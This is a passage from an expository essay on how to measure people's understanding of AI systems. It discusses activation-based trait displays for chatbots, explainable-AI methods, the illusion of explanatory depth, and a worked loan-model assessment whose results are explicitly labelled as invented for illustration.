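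Both music studies are now mainly of historical interest. Their programs used features that already had names, such as tempo, so the researchers could describe the mechanism in ordinary words. By contrast, the parts of a large language model have no such names until somebody works out what they do.

### A display of a chatbot's activations

Recent research has begun to show ordinary users some of what happens inside a language model. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) presents a display for people who design their own chatbots. The designer writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions such as "be supportive and honest". The display then shows how strongly the model's internal activity indicates traits such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (agreeing with the user too readily).

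To find the direction for empathy, the researchers had a small language model answer questions under instructions to be empathetic and then under instructions to be cold. They recorded its activations, the numbers that its parts take on as it processes text, and averaged them over each set of answers. Subtracting the cold average from the empathetic one gave a list of numbers, **b**, that stands for the direction of empathy. For a new system prompt, they took the activations **a** at its end and calculated a score:

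s = (**a** · **b**) / ‖**b**‖

The top of the fraction multiplies each number in **a** by the matching number in **b** and adds the results. The bottom is the length of **b**. The real lists have thousands of numbers, but if each had only two, with **b** = (3, 4) and **a** = (2, 1), the score would be (6 + 4) / 5 = 2. The researchers rescaled the scores so that users could compare traits, and drew them as a wheel with longer segments for stronger traits.

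Eighty people each designed a chatbot to give emotional support and talked to it for up to ten minutes. About half saw the wheel before they started talking, and the rest saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone first predicted how strongly their prompt would bring out each trait. They misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that could be analysed, mostly by overestimating good traits, such as honesty, and underestimating sycophancy.

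They made these predictions before seeing the wheel, so the study did not test whether the wheel makes people better at predicting. Karny and colleagues also marked the predictions against the display's own scores rather than what the chatbots went on to say, so a prediction could be marked correct even if it was wrong about the chatbot's behavior. They had checked the scores beforehand, but only against prompts that another model had written to express each trait at five strengths. The scores tracked the intended strength well for empathy and formality, but poorly for hallucination, the tendency to make things up.

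At the end, people who had seen the wheel trusted their chatbots more than the others did (5.60 against 5.13 on a seven-point scale). But they had started out slightly more trusting, and the change in trust during the experiment did not differ reliably between the groups, so the wheel may not explain the difference. The people who saw the wheel were also no more confident than the others that they could predict unintended behaviour. The two groups revised their prompts about equally often and ended up with similar chatbots.

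Kieras's experiment suggests why the wheel may have had so little effect. The wheel worked like the indicator lights on the phaser panel, but users had no diagram to go with it. They could see that a prompt scored high on sycophancy but not which words were responsible, so they had to find a better prompt by trial and error. Karny and colleagues suggest highlighting the influential words in future versions.

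A better test would give people new prompts, half of them with the wheel, and ask how each chatbot would reply to a message. The researchers could then send the message and check the predictions against the reply. They could also ask people to edit a prompt so that the chatbot becomes less sycophantic without becoming less kind, which would show whether they can use the display to change the chatbot's behaviour.

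### Explanations for predicting and for intervening

Predicting what a system will do and changing what it does may call for different explanations. Budding and Zednik (2024) argue in *Does Explainable AI Need Cognitive Models?* that people need both kinds before they can trust an AI system, and that most methods of explaining AI provide only one. A bank, for instance, should be able to predict whether its credit-scoring program will treat women and men equally. The maker of a self-driving car needs to know what to alter if the car fails to detect cyclists.

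Some methods approximate the system with a simpler model. LIME does this for single decisions, and other methods do it for the system's behaviour as a whole. Budding and Zednik call these methods top-down and compare them to psychology. The simpler model can predict behaviour well, but its parts need not correspond to anything inside the system. Suppose the formula 3I − 2D − 4M happened to reproduce every decision of the bank's network. An auditor could use it to predict the next decision, but she could not find out what would happen if an engineer altered part of the network by doubling the 2 in the formula.

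Bottom-up methods are more like neuroscience. Researchers pick a neuron or a small group of neurons and find out what makes it respond. An engineer who finds a neuron that responds to pointy ears can switch it off. But she may not know whether the network uses that neuron to recognise cats, or how the network will behave across thousands of ordinary photographs.

Budding and Zednik recommend what cognitive scientists call a cognitive model, a simplified account of the steps between input and output that has to fit both the system's behaviour and its internal workings. They see early examples in research on language models. Elhage and colleagues identified parts called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and make the word that followed it more likely to come next. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Patel", an induction head makes "Patel" more likely after the next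 "Mrs". This account predicts how the model will continue repeated patterns. When the researchers disabled the induction heads, the model became much worse at learning from examples in its prompt.

Another example is causal abstraction, which starts with a guess about the steps. Geiger and colleagues considered a network that adds three numbers. One guess is that it adds the first two, then adds the third to the subtotal. To test this, a researcher could run the network on 1, 2 and 3, and then on 4, 5 and 6. She would copy the activity from the place where she thinks the second run holds its subtotal, which should be 9, into the same place in the first run. If she is right, the network will output 9 + 3 = 12. If that place holds only the first number, it will output 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

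Budding and Zednik admit that these methods may not work for the largest models, and that altering one part of a network may damage others. Their contrast between the two groups of methods is a little too sharp, because by "intervention" they mean altering the inside of the system. A refused applicant only wants to change her own circumstances, and she may learn how from a top-down method. Because they write about methods rather than readers, researchers still need to test whether people who receive such an explanation can predict and intervene.

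To support both, an explanation would need few enough steps for a person to follow in her head, and someone would need to have matched each step to a part of the system by altering that part. The three-term rule meets both conditions, since it is the whole model. For the bank's network, suppose engineers report that it first calculates 3I − 2D and then subtracts 4M, and that they know where it holds the subtotal. The auditor can test her grasp of this on two applicants. The first has an income of 40,000, debts of 20,000 and one missed payment, so the subtotal is 8 and the score is 4. The second has an income of 60,000, debts of 10,000 and no missed payments, so the subtotal is 16. If the engineers replace the first applicant's subtotal with the second's while the network is scoring the first applicant, she should expect a score of 16 − 4 = 12 and an approval. An auditor who can predict ordinary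 decisions but not this one knows what the network does but not how it does it. If she predicts 12 and the network gives a different score, the engineers' explanation is wrong.

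## Why people's own ratings of their understanding mislead

People judge some kinds of their own knowledge much better than others, and they tend to overrate their grasp of how things work. Tests like these take time to write and mark, and the bank could instead ask its officers to rate their understanding of the loan model from 1 to 7 at the bottom of the leaflet. The trainer would have everyone's answer on the same day. The officers would probably answer honestly, but their ratings could still be too high.

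### Zippers, capitals and recipes

In 2002 the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices, and then tested that understanding. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the same effect, describes the procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated their understanding of how 48 things work, including zippers and can openers. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation in which each step led to the next, and rated themselves again. They also answered a question that required a grasp of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and gave a final rating.

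People rated their understanding of how something works lower after trying to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil called their initial overrating the illusion of explanatory depth. A loan officer might rate her understanding of the loan model a 6, start writing that it "looks at income and debts", and find that she can't say how much income makes up for how much debt. She has noticed a gap in her understanding, though she knows as much as she did before.

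People overrated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta. *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) describes adults as much more accurate judges of their knowledge in these other areas. This may be partly because people can check such knowledge quickly. Someone can try to recall the capital of Peru or run through a recipe in her head. But picturing a zipper, even though she has used one thousands of times, won't show her what is missing from her explanation of how it works.

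People judge their own knowledge of capitals, which is declarative, and of recipes, which is procedural, fairly well, so the illusion doesn't separate knowing that from knowing how. The trainer can therefore give more weight to an officer's claim that she knows the pass mark, or how to enter an application, than to a claim that she understands how the model reaches its decisions.

The comparison covers only procedures that people can put into words. An officer who has learned from hundreds of cases what reverses a refusal might well rate her understanding lower after trying to explain it, even though her advice would be as good as before.

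### Whether people mistake purpose for mechanism

Rozenblit and Keil suspected that people confuse knowing what a device does with knowing how it works. An officer asked how well she understands the loan model may think of what it is for, which she knows well, and give herself a 6. But the illusion also appeared for earthquakes and tides, which have no purpose to confuse with their mechanism, and this suggests that the confusion is not the whole cause. The illusion may have been somewhat weaker for them than for devices, but the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and Rozenblit and Keil called the confusion only "a small factor".

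Alter, Oppenheimer and Zemla (2010) asked people how well they understood how the parts of a ballpoint pen enable it to work, instead of how well they understood how the pen works. Zemla and Corral (2024) report in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* that people asked this way gave lower initial ratings, and that their ratings changed less after they tried to explain.

Another experiment by Alter and his colleagues gave less support to the idea that thinking about purposes inflates ratings. Some participants first wrote about why they do things such as driving a car, and others about how they do them. If the idea were right, those who wrote about why should have rated their understanding of devices higher. The exercise affected how far ratings fell after an explanation, but not the initial ratings. Zemla and Corral point out that describing how you drive a car means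 giving a procedure, not an account of the engine, so the exercise may not have drawn attention to mechanisms.

Zemla and Corral then tested the idea without asking students for explanations. In their first experiment, 329 students rated how well they understood how 41 devices work. Half saw each device whole, and half saw it with its parts exposed, such as a stapler in six pieces. The average rating was 5.37 out of 7 for whole devices and 4.22 for exposed ones, and the exposed version was rated lower for 40 of the 41 devices. But a student who saw parts she didn't recognise had good reason to lower her rating, however she interpreted the question.

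The second experiment avoided this problem by leaving out the pictures. Before or after each rating, 381 students judged a true-or-false statement about something else. One group read statements about purposes, such as "People use alarm clocks in order to wake up on time". Another read statements about mechanisms, such as the false claim that scars heal because the body releases serotonin into the wound. A third group read no statements.

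| Statements | Average rating of devices |
|---|---|
| About mechanisms | 4.84 |
| About purposes | 5.10 |
| None | 5.11 |

Statements about purposes made no difference, which is expected if people already think about purpose and use when asked whether they understand a device. Zemla and Corral warn against relying much on a lack of difference. The statements about mechanisms were also harder, so they may have lowered people's confidence in general. Their effect was about a quarter of a point, compared with more than a full point for the pictures, so unfamiliar parts may well account for most of the first result. Zemla also worked on the 2010 study, so a replication by an unconnected group would be useful.

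Zemla and Corral use "functional understanding" to mean both knowing how to operate a device and knowing what it is for, so their experiments can't show which of the two people mistake for understanding its mechanism. A loan officer who enters applications into an AI model all day has both kinds of knowledge, and either could make her feel that she understands how the model works.

### Explaining one thing and doubting another

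In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) had 240 people rate their understanding of six devices, explain one of them and rate all six again. Ratings fell for the device people had explained and for the five they hadn't. The usual account of the illusion is that trying to explain a zipper shows you what you don't know about zippers, which doesn't explain why ratings fell for the other five devices.

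In a second experiment, with 327 people, some participants copied out a description of a room instead of explaining anything. Their ratings also fell, by about half as much as those of people who had explained something. People may lower a rating because they have had more time to think, or because being asked twice suggests that their first answer was too high. A third experiment mixed devices with natural phenomena and political questions. Trying to explain one thing still lowered people's ratings of how well they understood others, even when the things had as little in common as zippers and snow.

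These results could still fit the idea that people confuse purpose with mechanism. Explaining any device may remind people that "understand how it works" refers to the mechanism, so they rate everything else by that stricter standard. Meyers and colleagues tried to rule this out in the second experiment by telling people from the start to consider whether they could give the causal chain, but ratings still fell. They suggest that failing to explain one thing makes people humbler about other things, or that the illusion is a form of general overconfidence. General overconfidence would not easily explain why people judge their knowledge of recipes and capitals well, but nobody in these experiments rated that knowledge after failing to explain a zipper.

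So confusion between purpose and mechanism probably contributes to the illusion without being its main cause. The bank can easily reduce this confusion by asking officers separately how well they could explain the way income, debt and missed payments produce a decision, and whether they know what the score is for. The trainer should also not read too much into a fall in ratings. If an officer's rating drops from 6 to 4 after she explains the loan model, it might have dropped just as much after she explained a helicopter, or even after she copied out a paragraph.

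### Feeling able to predict a classifier

Ratings of AI systems can go wrong for similar reasons. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) compared how well people felt they could predict a simple program with how well they actually predicted it. The program classified restaurant reviews as positive or negative, sometimes in odd ways. For example, it handled "do not" differently from "don't" and classified "Wasn't good..." as positive. Two hundred people each saw 20 of its decisions, half of them wrong. They then predicted its decisions on new reviews and rated how predictable it was.

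On average, people rated their ability to predict the program 5.39 out of 7. The correlation between these ratings and the accuracy of their predictions was 0.05, so people who felt more able to predict the program were hardly any better at it.

The ratings also did not always rise and fall with the accuracy of people's predictions. Some people saw each decision explained with a heat map that highlighted the important words, and others saw the same numbers as a bar chart. The heat map led to higher ratings, but the form of explanation made no reliable difference to how accurate people's predictions were. When Schuff and colleagues made the program more random for two groups of 25 people, their predictions were clearly worse, but their ratings were not reliably lower.

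One result seems to contradict the rest. In a statistical model that accounted for trust, time spent and several other factors, people who felt more able to predict the program did predict it moderately better. Trust may explain the difference. People who trusted the program more tended to feel more able to predict it but made worse predictions, which could hide the link between ratings and skill in a simple comparison. So the ratings may contain some information about skill, but the trainer couldn't extract it from the ratings alone.

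Schuff and colleagues suggest that participants showed the illusion of explanatory depth, because everyone can tell whether a review is favourable and they may have mistaken this ability for knowing how the program would classify it. The scale did distinguish between groups that should have differed when the researchers used it with a program that classified invented shapes, about which nobody has opinions. Their suggestion is plausible, but they didn't test the illusion directly by having people explain the program and then rate themselves again. Language models also do far more than sort reviews, and the correlation might be higher or lower for people who talk to one every day.

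People may also overrate their understanding of AI for other reasons. Zemla and Corral describe experiments in which people felt they understood something better when they had access to the internet, or when they heard that scientists understood it. Similarly, an officer who hears that the bank's engineers have worked out how its network operates may feel that she understands it better. In another experiment, people who had watched a video of a pilot landing a plane became more confident that they could land one safely, although a professional pilot called the video "100% useless". *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* argues that answers from AI could make the problem worse, because people may think they know whatever they can easily look up, and may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one if they trust its source. The experiments on internet access make this argument believable,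 but it is not itself an experimental result.

### People want to hear the purpose first

The trainer might also ask officers how they would like the leaflet to explain the model. In 2023, McCarthy and Keil found that adults strongly prefer explanations that cover what a thing is for before how it works. McCarthy, Courtney and Keil (2024), in *Strong but wrong*, asked 60 more adults and found the same preference. These adults also believed that people typically have to learn the function first, and that mechanisms are harder to learn.

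McCarthy and colleagues then taught people about unfamiliar things, such as a laser welder and the swim bladder of a fish. One experiment, with 96 adults, compared a lesson that began with the function, a lesson that began with the mechanism, and no lesson. In another, 80 adults learned only the function or only the mechanism. Everyone answered three multiple-choice questions about each, and someone guessing would get 0.75 of the three right on average:

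| Lesson | Function questions right, out of 3 | Mechanism questions right, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.06 | 1.09 |
| Both, in either order | 2.83 | 2.16 |
| Function only | 2.75 | 1.97 |
| Mechanism only | 2.13 | 2.34 |

People were right that mechanisms are harder to learn, but the order of the lesson made no reliable difference to either score. Those who heard the mechanism first scored slightly higher on the mechanism questions, by about 0.4 of a question, which is the opposite of what you would expect from people's preference. With about 32 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit of either order. The bank can put the purpose first if its officers prefer that, but their preference isn't evidence that they will learn more.

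The last two rows of the table also show that tests can mislead. People who had learned only the function got almost two of the three mechanism questions right, far more than people who had no lesson. *Children's unexpected inferences across knowledge types* (McCarthy, Courtney and Keil, 2024) reports that children aged six to nine can also infer a mechanism after learning only the function. In the adult study, pictures in the lesson may have given some answers away. Still, knowing what a thing is for can help people choose the most sensible mechanism from a list, so the trainer should ask how much the score depends on debt, not just whether debt lowers it.

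### What ratings are good for

The trainer can learn from ratings how people feel about a system, which a test score would not reveal. Those feelings affect what people do with the system. An officer who finds the loan model unpredictable may check decisions that need no checking, and one who finds it completely predictable may stop checking altogether.

Ratings can also show when a good teaching method is at risk of failing. Schuff and colleagues describe a study by Deslauriers and others in which students learned more from classes that made them take part than from lectures, but felt that they had learned less. The students seem to have taken the extra effort as a sign that they were learning badly. A teacher who looked only at these feelings would have gone back to lecturing, but a teacher who ignored them might have been surprised when students complained or lost interest. The same could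 happen at the bank if practice with real applications teaches officers more than reading the leaflet but leaves them less confident.

For these uses, the wording of the questions matters. Researchers often make up a question for a single study without checking what it measures. Schuff and colleagues began with 60 statements, reduced them to six using experts and interviews, and tested those on 200 people. Respondents rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7, and their score is the average. Two statements concern whether they can tell what the system will do, and two whether they have seen enough of its behaviour to predict it. The last two concern whether it behaves consistently and for reasons they can identify. An officer who feels she hasn't seen enough decisions needs more examples, while one who thinks the model is erratic may need to hear that it follows a fixed rule.

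The scale measures perceived predictability, and given the near-zero correlation, nobody should report its scores as understanding. Ratings of preference and trust need the same care. In Buçinca and colleagues' decision test, most people preferred the explanation that made them worse at catching mistakes. People who saw Karny and colleagues' wheel reported more trust in their chatbots than other participants did, although the chatbots were much alike.

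### Rating, explaining, testing and rating again

Rozenblit and Keil's procedure works for the loan model with only small changes. The trainer collects a rating, asks for an explanation, gives a test, collects a second rating and reports how far each rating was from the test score.

To make the comparison possible, the rating and the score should use the same units. A 6 on a seven-point scale doesn't correspond to any particular number of correct answers. The trainer can instead tell an officer that she will see ten refused applications and have to find the smallest rise in income that would reverse each refusal, then ask how many she expects to get right. Suppose she says nine. She next writes down how the model reaches its decisions, without the leaflet. She takes the test and gets five right. Before she sees her marks, the trainer asks how many she thinks she got right, and she says six:

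first gap = 9 − 5 = 4

second gap = 6 − 5 = 1

The officer overestimated herself by four applications at first and by one at the end. She has to make the first estimate before the explanation, because explaining the rule would lower it. The explanation comes before the test because the questions could remind her of parts of the rule. The trainer should show her the correct answers only after the second estimate, because she may learn from them, and a higher estimate could then be justified.

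This procedure can't show whether the explanation or the test made her lower her estimate. To find out, the trainer can ask for another estimate between the two. A second group should copy out a passage of similar length instead of explaining the model, because Meyers and colleagues found that ratings fall even without an explanation. If the average estimate falls from 9 to 6 in the group that explains and from 9 to 7.5 in the group that copies, explaining accounts for half of the first group's fall.

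Averaging the gaps between officers' expected and actual scores can hide how badly they judge their own understanding. Suppose two officers each get six applications right, but one expected nine and the other three. Their average gap is zero, although each was off by three. The trainer should therefore report each officer's gap, or at least the average size of the gaps regardless of direction.

She should also report the correlation between estimates and scores, which shows how well the estimates rank the officers. If every officer overestimated her score by exactly three, the estimates would all be wrong but the ranking would be right, so the trainer could still use them to decide who needs help first. She couldn't do that with estimates like the ratings in the study by Schuff and colleagues.

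Even an officer who correctly predicts her total score may not know which of her answers are wrong. If she expects to get five out of ten and does, she could still be confident about the five she got wrong. At work she needs to recognise which applicants' cases to take to a colleague, so the trainer should ask her to mark the answers she would want checked, then count how many of her mistakes she marked.

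## A worked assessment of two explanations of one model

The trainer now has a test for each of the four cells and a way to compare officers' ratings with their scores. Suppose the bank asks her to choose between two accurate leaflets about the loan model. One gives the model's purpose, which is to lend to people likely to repay and turn the others away. The other gives its rule, with the three weights and the pass mark.

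She randomly divides 180 people into three groups of 60. One group reads the purpose leaflet, one reads the rule leaflet, and one reads about the bank's opening hours. All the results are invented to illustrate how to analyse such an experiment. They are not evidence of how real people respond to either kind of explanation.

### The questions and the results

Everyone hands back the leaflet, answers ten questions for each cell, and then rates their understanding of the model from 1 to 7. Here is one question from each set:

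| Cell | Sample question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the purpose | What is a high score meant to tell the bank about an applicant? | That the applicant is likely to repay |
| Stating the rule | How many points does each missed payment cost? | Four |
| Judging a new use | Could the score help the bank choose which borrowers to phone before a repayment is due? | Yes, because borrowers with low scores are the likeliest to miss it |
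| Reversing a refusal | An applicant has an income of 50,000, debts of 40,000 and one missed payment. Which is the smallest repayment that would get her the loan: 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000? | 10,000, which raises her score from 3 to 5 |

*Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes a study that used questions much like the last one. Participants had to name a single feature that an applicant could change to receive a particular score. They could no longer look up the answer in the system, so they had to rely on what they had learned earlier. Another question asked whether a certain feature mattered most for all applicants, which would identify people who had mistaken an explanation of one decision for a description of the whole model.

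In the invented results below, the first four rows give the average share of questions that people answered correctly, and each gain is the difference from the group that got no explanation.

| | No explanation | Purpose | Rule | Gain from purpose | Gain from rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the purpose | .40 | .85 | .50 | .45 | .10 |
| Stating the rule | .20 | .25 | .80 | .05 | .60 |
| Judging a new use | .50 | .75 | .55 | .25 | .05 |
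| Reversing a refusal | .35 | .40 | .50 | .05 | .15 |
| Self-rating out of 7 | 3.1 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 2.3 | 2.4 |

Someone guessing would score .50 on the questions about new uses, if those all have yes-or-no answers, and .33 when choosing among three repayments. So people with no explanation did about as well as guessers on both practical tests, and the rule leaflet barely improved people's judgment of new uses.

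The two groups learned different things, although their self-ratings differ by only a tenth of a point. People who read the purpose leaflet scored .35 higher on stating the purpose and .20 higher on judging a new use. People who read the rule leaflet scored .55 higher on stating the rule and .10 higher on reversing a refusal. A bank that had collected only the self-ratings would conclude that the leaflets worked equally well.

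Averaging the test scores would also hide this difference. The average over all four cells is .56 for the purpose leaflet and .59 for the rule leaflet, so a single score for "understanding" would make the leaflets look nearly as similar as the ratings do.

The wording of the rating can add to the problem. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a study of a system that makes recommendations to groups, separated people's test scores from their ratings of their own understanding. The ratings came from two statements, one about how the model works and one about being able to predict it. Neither statement covers purpose, so a bank that used them would need to add a third.

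### Stating the rule and using it

The rule leaflet raised the score for stating the rule by .60 but the score for reversing a refusal by only .15. Both scores had plenty of room to improve. The leaflet removed three quarters of the errors in stating the rule (.60 ÷ .80) and less than a quarter of the errors in reversing a refusal (.15 ÷ .65).

The trainer can find out why by giving the leaflet back and setting ten more refusals. If people now do well, they had forgotten a weight or the pass mark. If they still do badly, they probably don't know how to work backwards from the pass mark to a repayment, and a worked example would help them more than another copy of the rule.

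The averages also can't show whether the people who reversed refusals were the ones who could state the rule. Suppose the trainer sets a threshold for each skill and finds that 48 of the 60 people can state the rule and 30 can reverse a refusal. All 30 may be among the 48. But if the 12 people who can't state the rule can all reverse refusals, only 18 people have both skills, and those 12 are like the better sugar factory managers, who could do more than they could explain. The trainer needs to count how many people have both skills, each skill alone, and neither.

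### How certain the gain is

A different 60 people would have produced slightly different averages, so the trainer needs to know how far the gain of .15 could be from the true one. Suppose individual scores for reversing refusals have a standard deviation of .25 in each group, meaning that people typically score about .25 above or below their group's average. The standard error of the gain combines the uncertainty in the two averages:

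standard error = √(.25²/60 + .25²/60) ≈ .046

The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the gain:

.15 ± 1.96 × .046 ≈ .06 to .24

If the trainer repeated the experiment many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals she calculated this way would contain the true gain. This one excludes zero, so the rule leaflet probably helps people to reverse refusals. She can't say much about how useful it is, because a gain of .06 means one more correct answer in about 17 refusals, while a gain of .24 means one more in about four.

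With the same standard deviation, the purpose leaflet's gain of .05 has an interval from −.04 to .14, so the leaflet may have had no effect on this task. The difference of .10 between the leaflets has an interval from .01 to .19. The rule leaflet is probably better for reversing refusals, but this interval barely excludes zero.

Asking each person ten questions instead of one makes the interval much narrower. With one question, each person would score either 0 or 1, and the standard error would be about .089. The interval would run from slightly below zero to more than .30, so the trainer could not rule out that the leaflet was useless. The calculation treats the ten refusals as fixed. If they were unusually easy to reverse, the interval would overstate how much the leaflet helps with other refusals, however many people took the test.

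Small gains can easily fail to appear in a new study. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared three kinds of explanation with no explanation. Only counterfactual explanations that gave an interval of values produced a reliable improvement. Those that gave a single changed value did not, although earlier research had supported them.

### Which leaflet for whom

A refused applicant wants to know how to get a different answer, so the row that matters to her is the one on reversing a refusal. The rule leaflet is the better of the two, but people who read it still got half of those questions wrong. The bank would do better to send her neither leaflet and tell her that repaying 10,000 would be enough to reverse the refusal. The experiment did not test that explanation, so the trainer should add it before deciding what to send to applicants.

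The law in some places supports the same conclusion. In 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on a case in which an Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), people must be able to understand which of their data the system used and how. Giving them the algorithm is not enough, but it may be appropriate to tell them how far different data would have changed the result.

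American rules require less. Regulation B requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. Citing internal policies or a failure to reach a qualifying score is not sufficient under the regulation, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, quotes in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022). The purpose leaflet would therefore probably not meet this requirement. But under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, an official interpretation of the regulation, the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A letter that listed "debts" and "missed payments" could meet this standard without telling her what to do about either.

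The bank should be careful about asking people which explanation they find clearest. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of AI-assisted loan decisions, people who received counterfactual explanations reported understanding the AI's information less well than people who received no explanation. A bank that relied on such ratings might drop the kind of explanation most useful to an applicant.

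For a loan officer, the choice depends on her duties. If she relays decisions and has to notice when a colleague proposes an unsuitable use for the score, the purpose leaflet is clearly better. If she also advises refused applicants, she needs the rule and some practice in using it. The trainer can't add the gains from each leaflet to predict how well an officer would do with both, because one leaflet might make the other easier to follow or distract from it. To find out, the trainer would need a fourth group that reads both.

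None of the four cells tests whether an officer notices bad decisions, which is part of the monitoring described on the European Commission's *Article 14* page about the EU's AI Act. An officer who scores well in all four would still need the separate test with bad decisions mixed into her ordinary work.

The auditor needs the rule leaflet. She will have the formula on her desk, so the gain of .60 in stating it from memory hardly matters. The .50 for reversing refusals matters more, since it suggests that someone who has read a rule may still be unable to find its consequences. The trainer should test auditors separately, with the formula in front of them, on tasks such as finding a person who habitually fails to pay and still gets a loan. The auditor also needs to know the purpose, or she can't tell whether that approval is a defect.

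### The look-up table and the equation

So far the trainer has treated a higher score as a sign of better understanding. It is a further question whether the score is the understanding or only evidence of it. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, discuss this with two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One system, LOOK-UP, has a table of past observations. The other, EQUATION, calculates the distance from the formula

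d = ½gt²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. The formula ignores air resistance, so EQUATION can be less accurate than LOOK-UP for times that are in the table. On a particular test, LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76 per cent.

Two scientists could agree on these figures and still disagree about which system understands falling objects better. One might count doing well on the test as at least part of understanding, and choose LOOK-UP. The other might treat the score as only indirect evidence of understanding, and choose EQUATION because it represents how distance depends on time.

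Chen and colleagues describe two families of accounts of understanding without endorsing either, and each makes sense of some of what researchers do. Understanding consists in having the right things inside, such as an accurate representation of what depends on what, on a model-based account, and in what the system can do on an ability-based account. Either can add a requirement about conscious experience or about the system's history, such as that it learned from real falling objects.

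Model-based and ability-based accounts both have difficulties. A model-based account needs a criterion for which internal properties count, and those properties may have no effect on behaviour. Chen and colleagues imagine a person who often misapplies Newton's law of gravitation even though her brain encodes it, and suggest we might hesitate to credit her with understanding it. An ability-based account needs a way to tell which ability a set of right answers demonstrates. EQUATION's success with objects in a vacuum might show some understanding of falling objects in general, or only of medium-sized objects in a vacuum.

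*Machine understanding* is mainly about what machines understand. Chen and colleagues liken EQUATION to a Chinese speaker, and LOOK-UP to someone who doesn't know Chinese but answers messages in it by following an instruction book. They briefly suggest that their framework also suits people's understanding of machines, but they don't use the look-up table and the equation to assess that understanding. Applying the contrast to loan officers therefore extends their argument.

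The extension shows why two reasonable people could read the rule leaflet's results differently. Someone with a model-based view might be impressed by the .80, because people who can state the rule seem to have the right model in their heads. Someone with an ability-based view would look at the .50 instead. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) requires both an adequate internal model and reliable prediction. It is also about machines, but many of the leaflet's readers would fall short of a similar standard for people.

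For the bank, the score is best treated as evidence of understanding on either account. This is obvious on a model-based account. It also holds on an ability-based account, because the ability that matters is advising whoever comes to the desk, and ten refusals are only a sample of those cases. Chen and colleagues observe that AI researchers treat benchmarks similarly, usually drawing conclusions about a more general ability than solving the test problems.

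The strength of the evidence depends on who took the test. Chen and colleagues give the example of the American bar exam, on which GPT-4, an older language model, scored in the top 10 per cent. A law student's high score is good evidence of legal understanding because we can assume a lot about how students learn to pass the exam. Those assumptions may not hold for a language model. They may not hold for all loan officers either, because an officer who learned from old cases could get the same score as one who learned the rule.

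### Cases that memory cannot answer

Chen and colleagues point out that a new question distinguishes the two systems. If LOOK-UP has entries for two and three seconds, it has no answer for two and a half, while EQUATION gives about 31 metres. The officer's test should likewise include refusals she has not seen, because people judging a case they have already learned may just be recalling the answer, as Izydorczyk and Bröder (2021) argue in *Exemplar-based judgment or direct recall*.

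New cases are not always enough to test understanding. Unlike a table, an officer who has never seen a particular refusal can give the answer from the most similar one she remembers, and she will often be right. *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences* (Herzog and Goldwater, 2025) uses a task from McDaniel and colleagues in which people predict how much of one invented element a Martian organism releases after absorbing another. The correct answers form a V. In training, people see only inputs between 80 and 120, close to the bottom of the V, where no answer is higher than about 51. At an input of 150, the right answer is about 120.

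McDaniel and colleagues found that everyone could predict new values within the range they had practised, but only some people could predict beyond it. The others gave answers no higher than those they had seen in training. *Function estimation* reports a similar split in an experiment by DeLosh and colleagues, who trained people on a parabola, the same kind of curve that EQUATION uses. According to the paper, some people continued along the curve, while others repeated the answer for the nearest input they had memorised.

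Cases far from the familiar ones therefore separate people who know the rule from people who remember examples, as do cases that look familiar but have a different answer. Herzog and Goldwater also had people learn to sort made-up words into plants, which ended in "t", and animals, which ended in "k". They then changed "lonsink", an animal in training, to "lonsint". Someone who knows the rule will call it a plant, while someone who goes by resemblance will probably call it an animal.

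The trainer can write loan questions on the same principle. Suppose an officer has learned from past refusals, including that of the applicant with an income of 40,000, debts of 20,000 and one missed payment, and that no repayment in those cases was larger than 15,000. The trainer asks how much debt each of these applicants must repay:

| Applicant | Score | Answer from the rule | Likely answer from memory |
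|---|---|---|---|
| The same applicant | 4 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Income 50,000, debts 35,000, one missed payment | 4 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Income 40,000, debts 20,000, two missed payments | 0 | No repayment is enough | 5,000 |
| Income 200,000, debts 300,000, no missed payments | 0 | 25,000 | 15,000 or less |

The second applicant is new, but the officer's answer doesn't help the trainer judge whether the officer understands the rule. The third differs from a familiar applicant by one missed payment, and even clearing all her debts would only raise her score to 4. An officer who gets the last two right has probably grasped the rule, or something close to it, while one who gets only the first two right has probably remembered examples.

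Which officer scores higher can depend on the mix of questions. Suppose the officer who relies on memory gets 83 per cent of familiar refusals right. Where memory doesn't help, she guesses among three possible answers and gets a third right. A colleague who knows the rule but makes arithmetic mistakes gets 76 per cent of both kinds right. The first officer scores higher on a test of only familiar refusals, but they tie if memory doesn't help with about one question in seven. If it doesn't help with half, she scores 58 per cent and her colleague still scores 76. The trainer should therefore report scores for the two kinds separately.

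Many officers will fall between these extremes. Seitz, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying similarity- and rule-based processes in quantitative judgments*, use a model in which a person's judgment is a weighted average:

judgment = α × (answer from similar cases) + (1 − α) × (answer from the rule)

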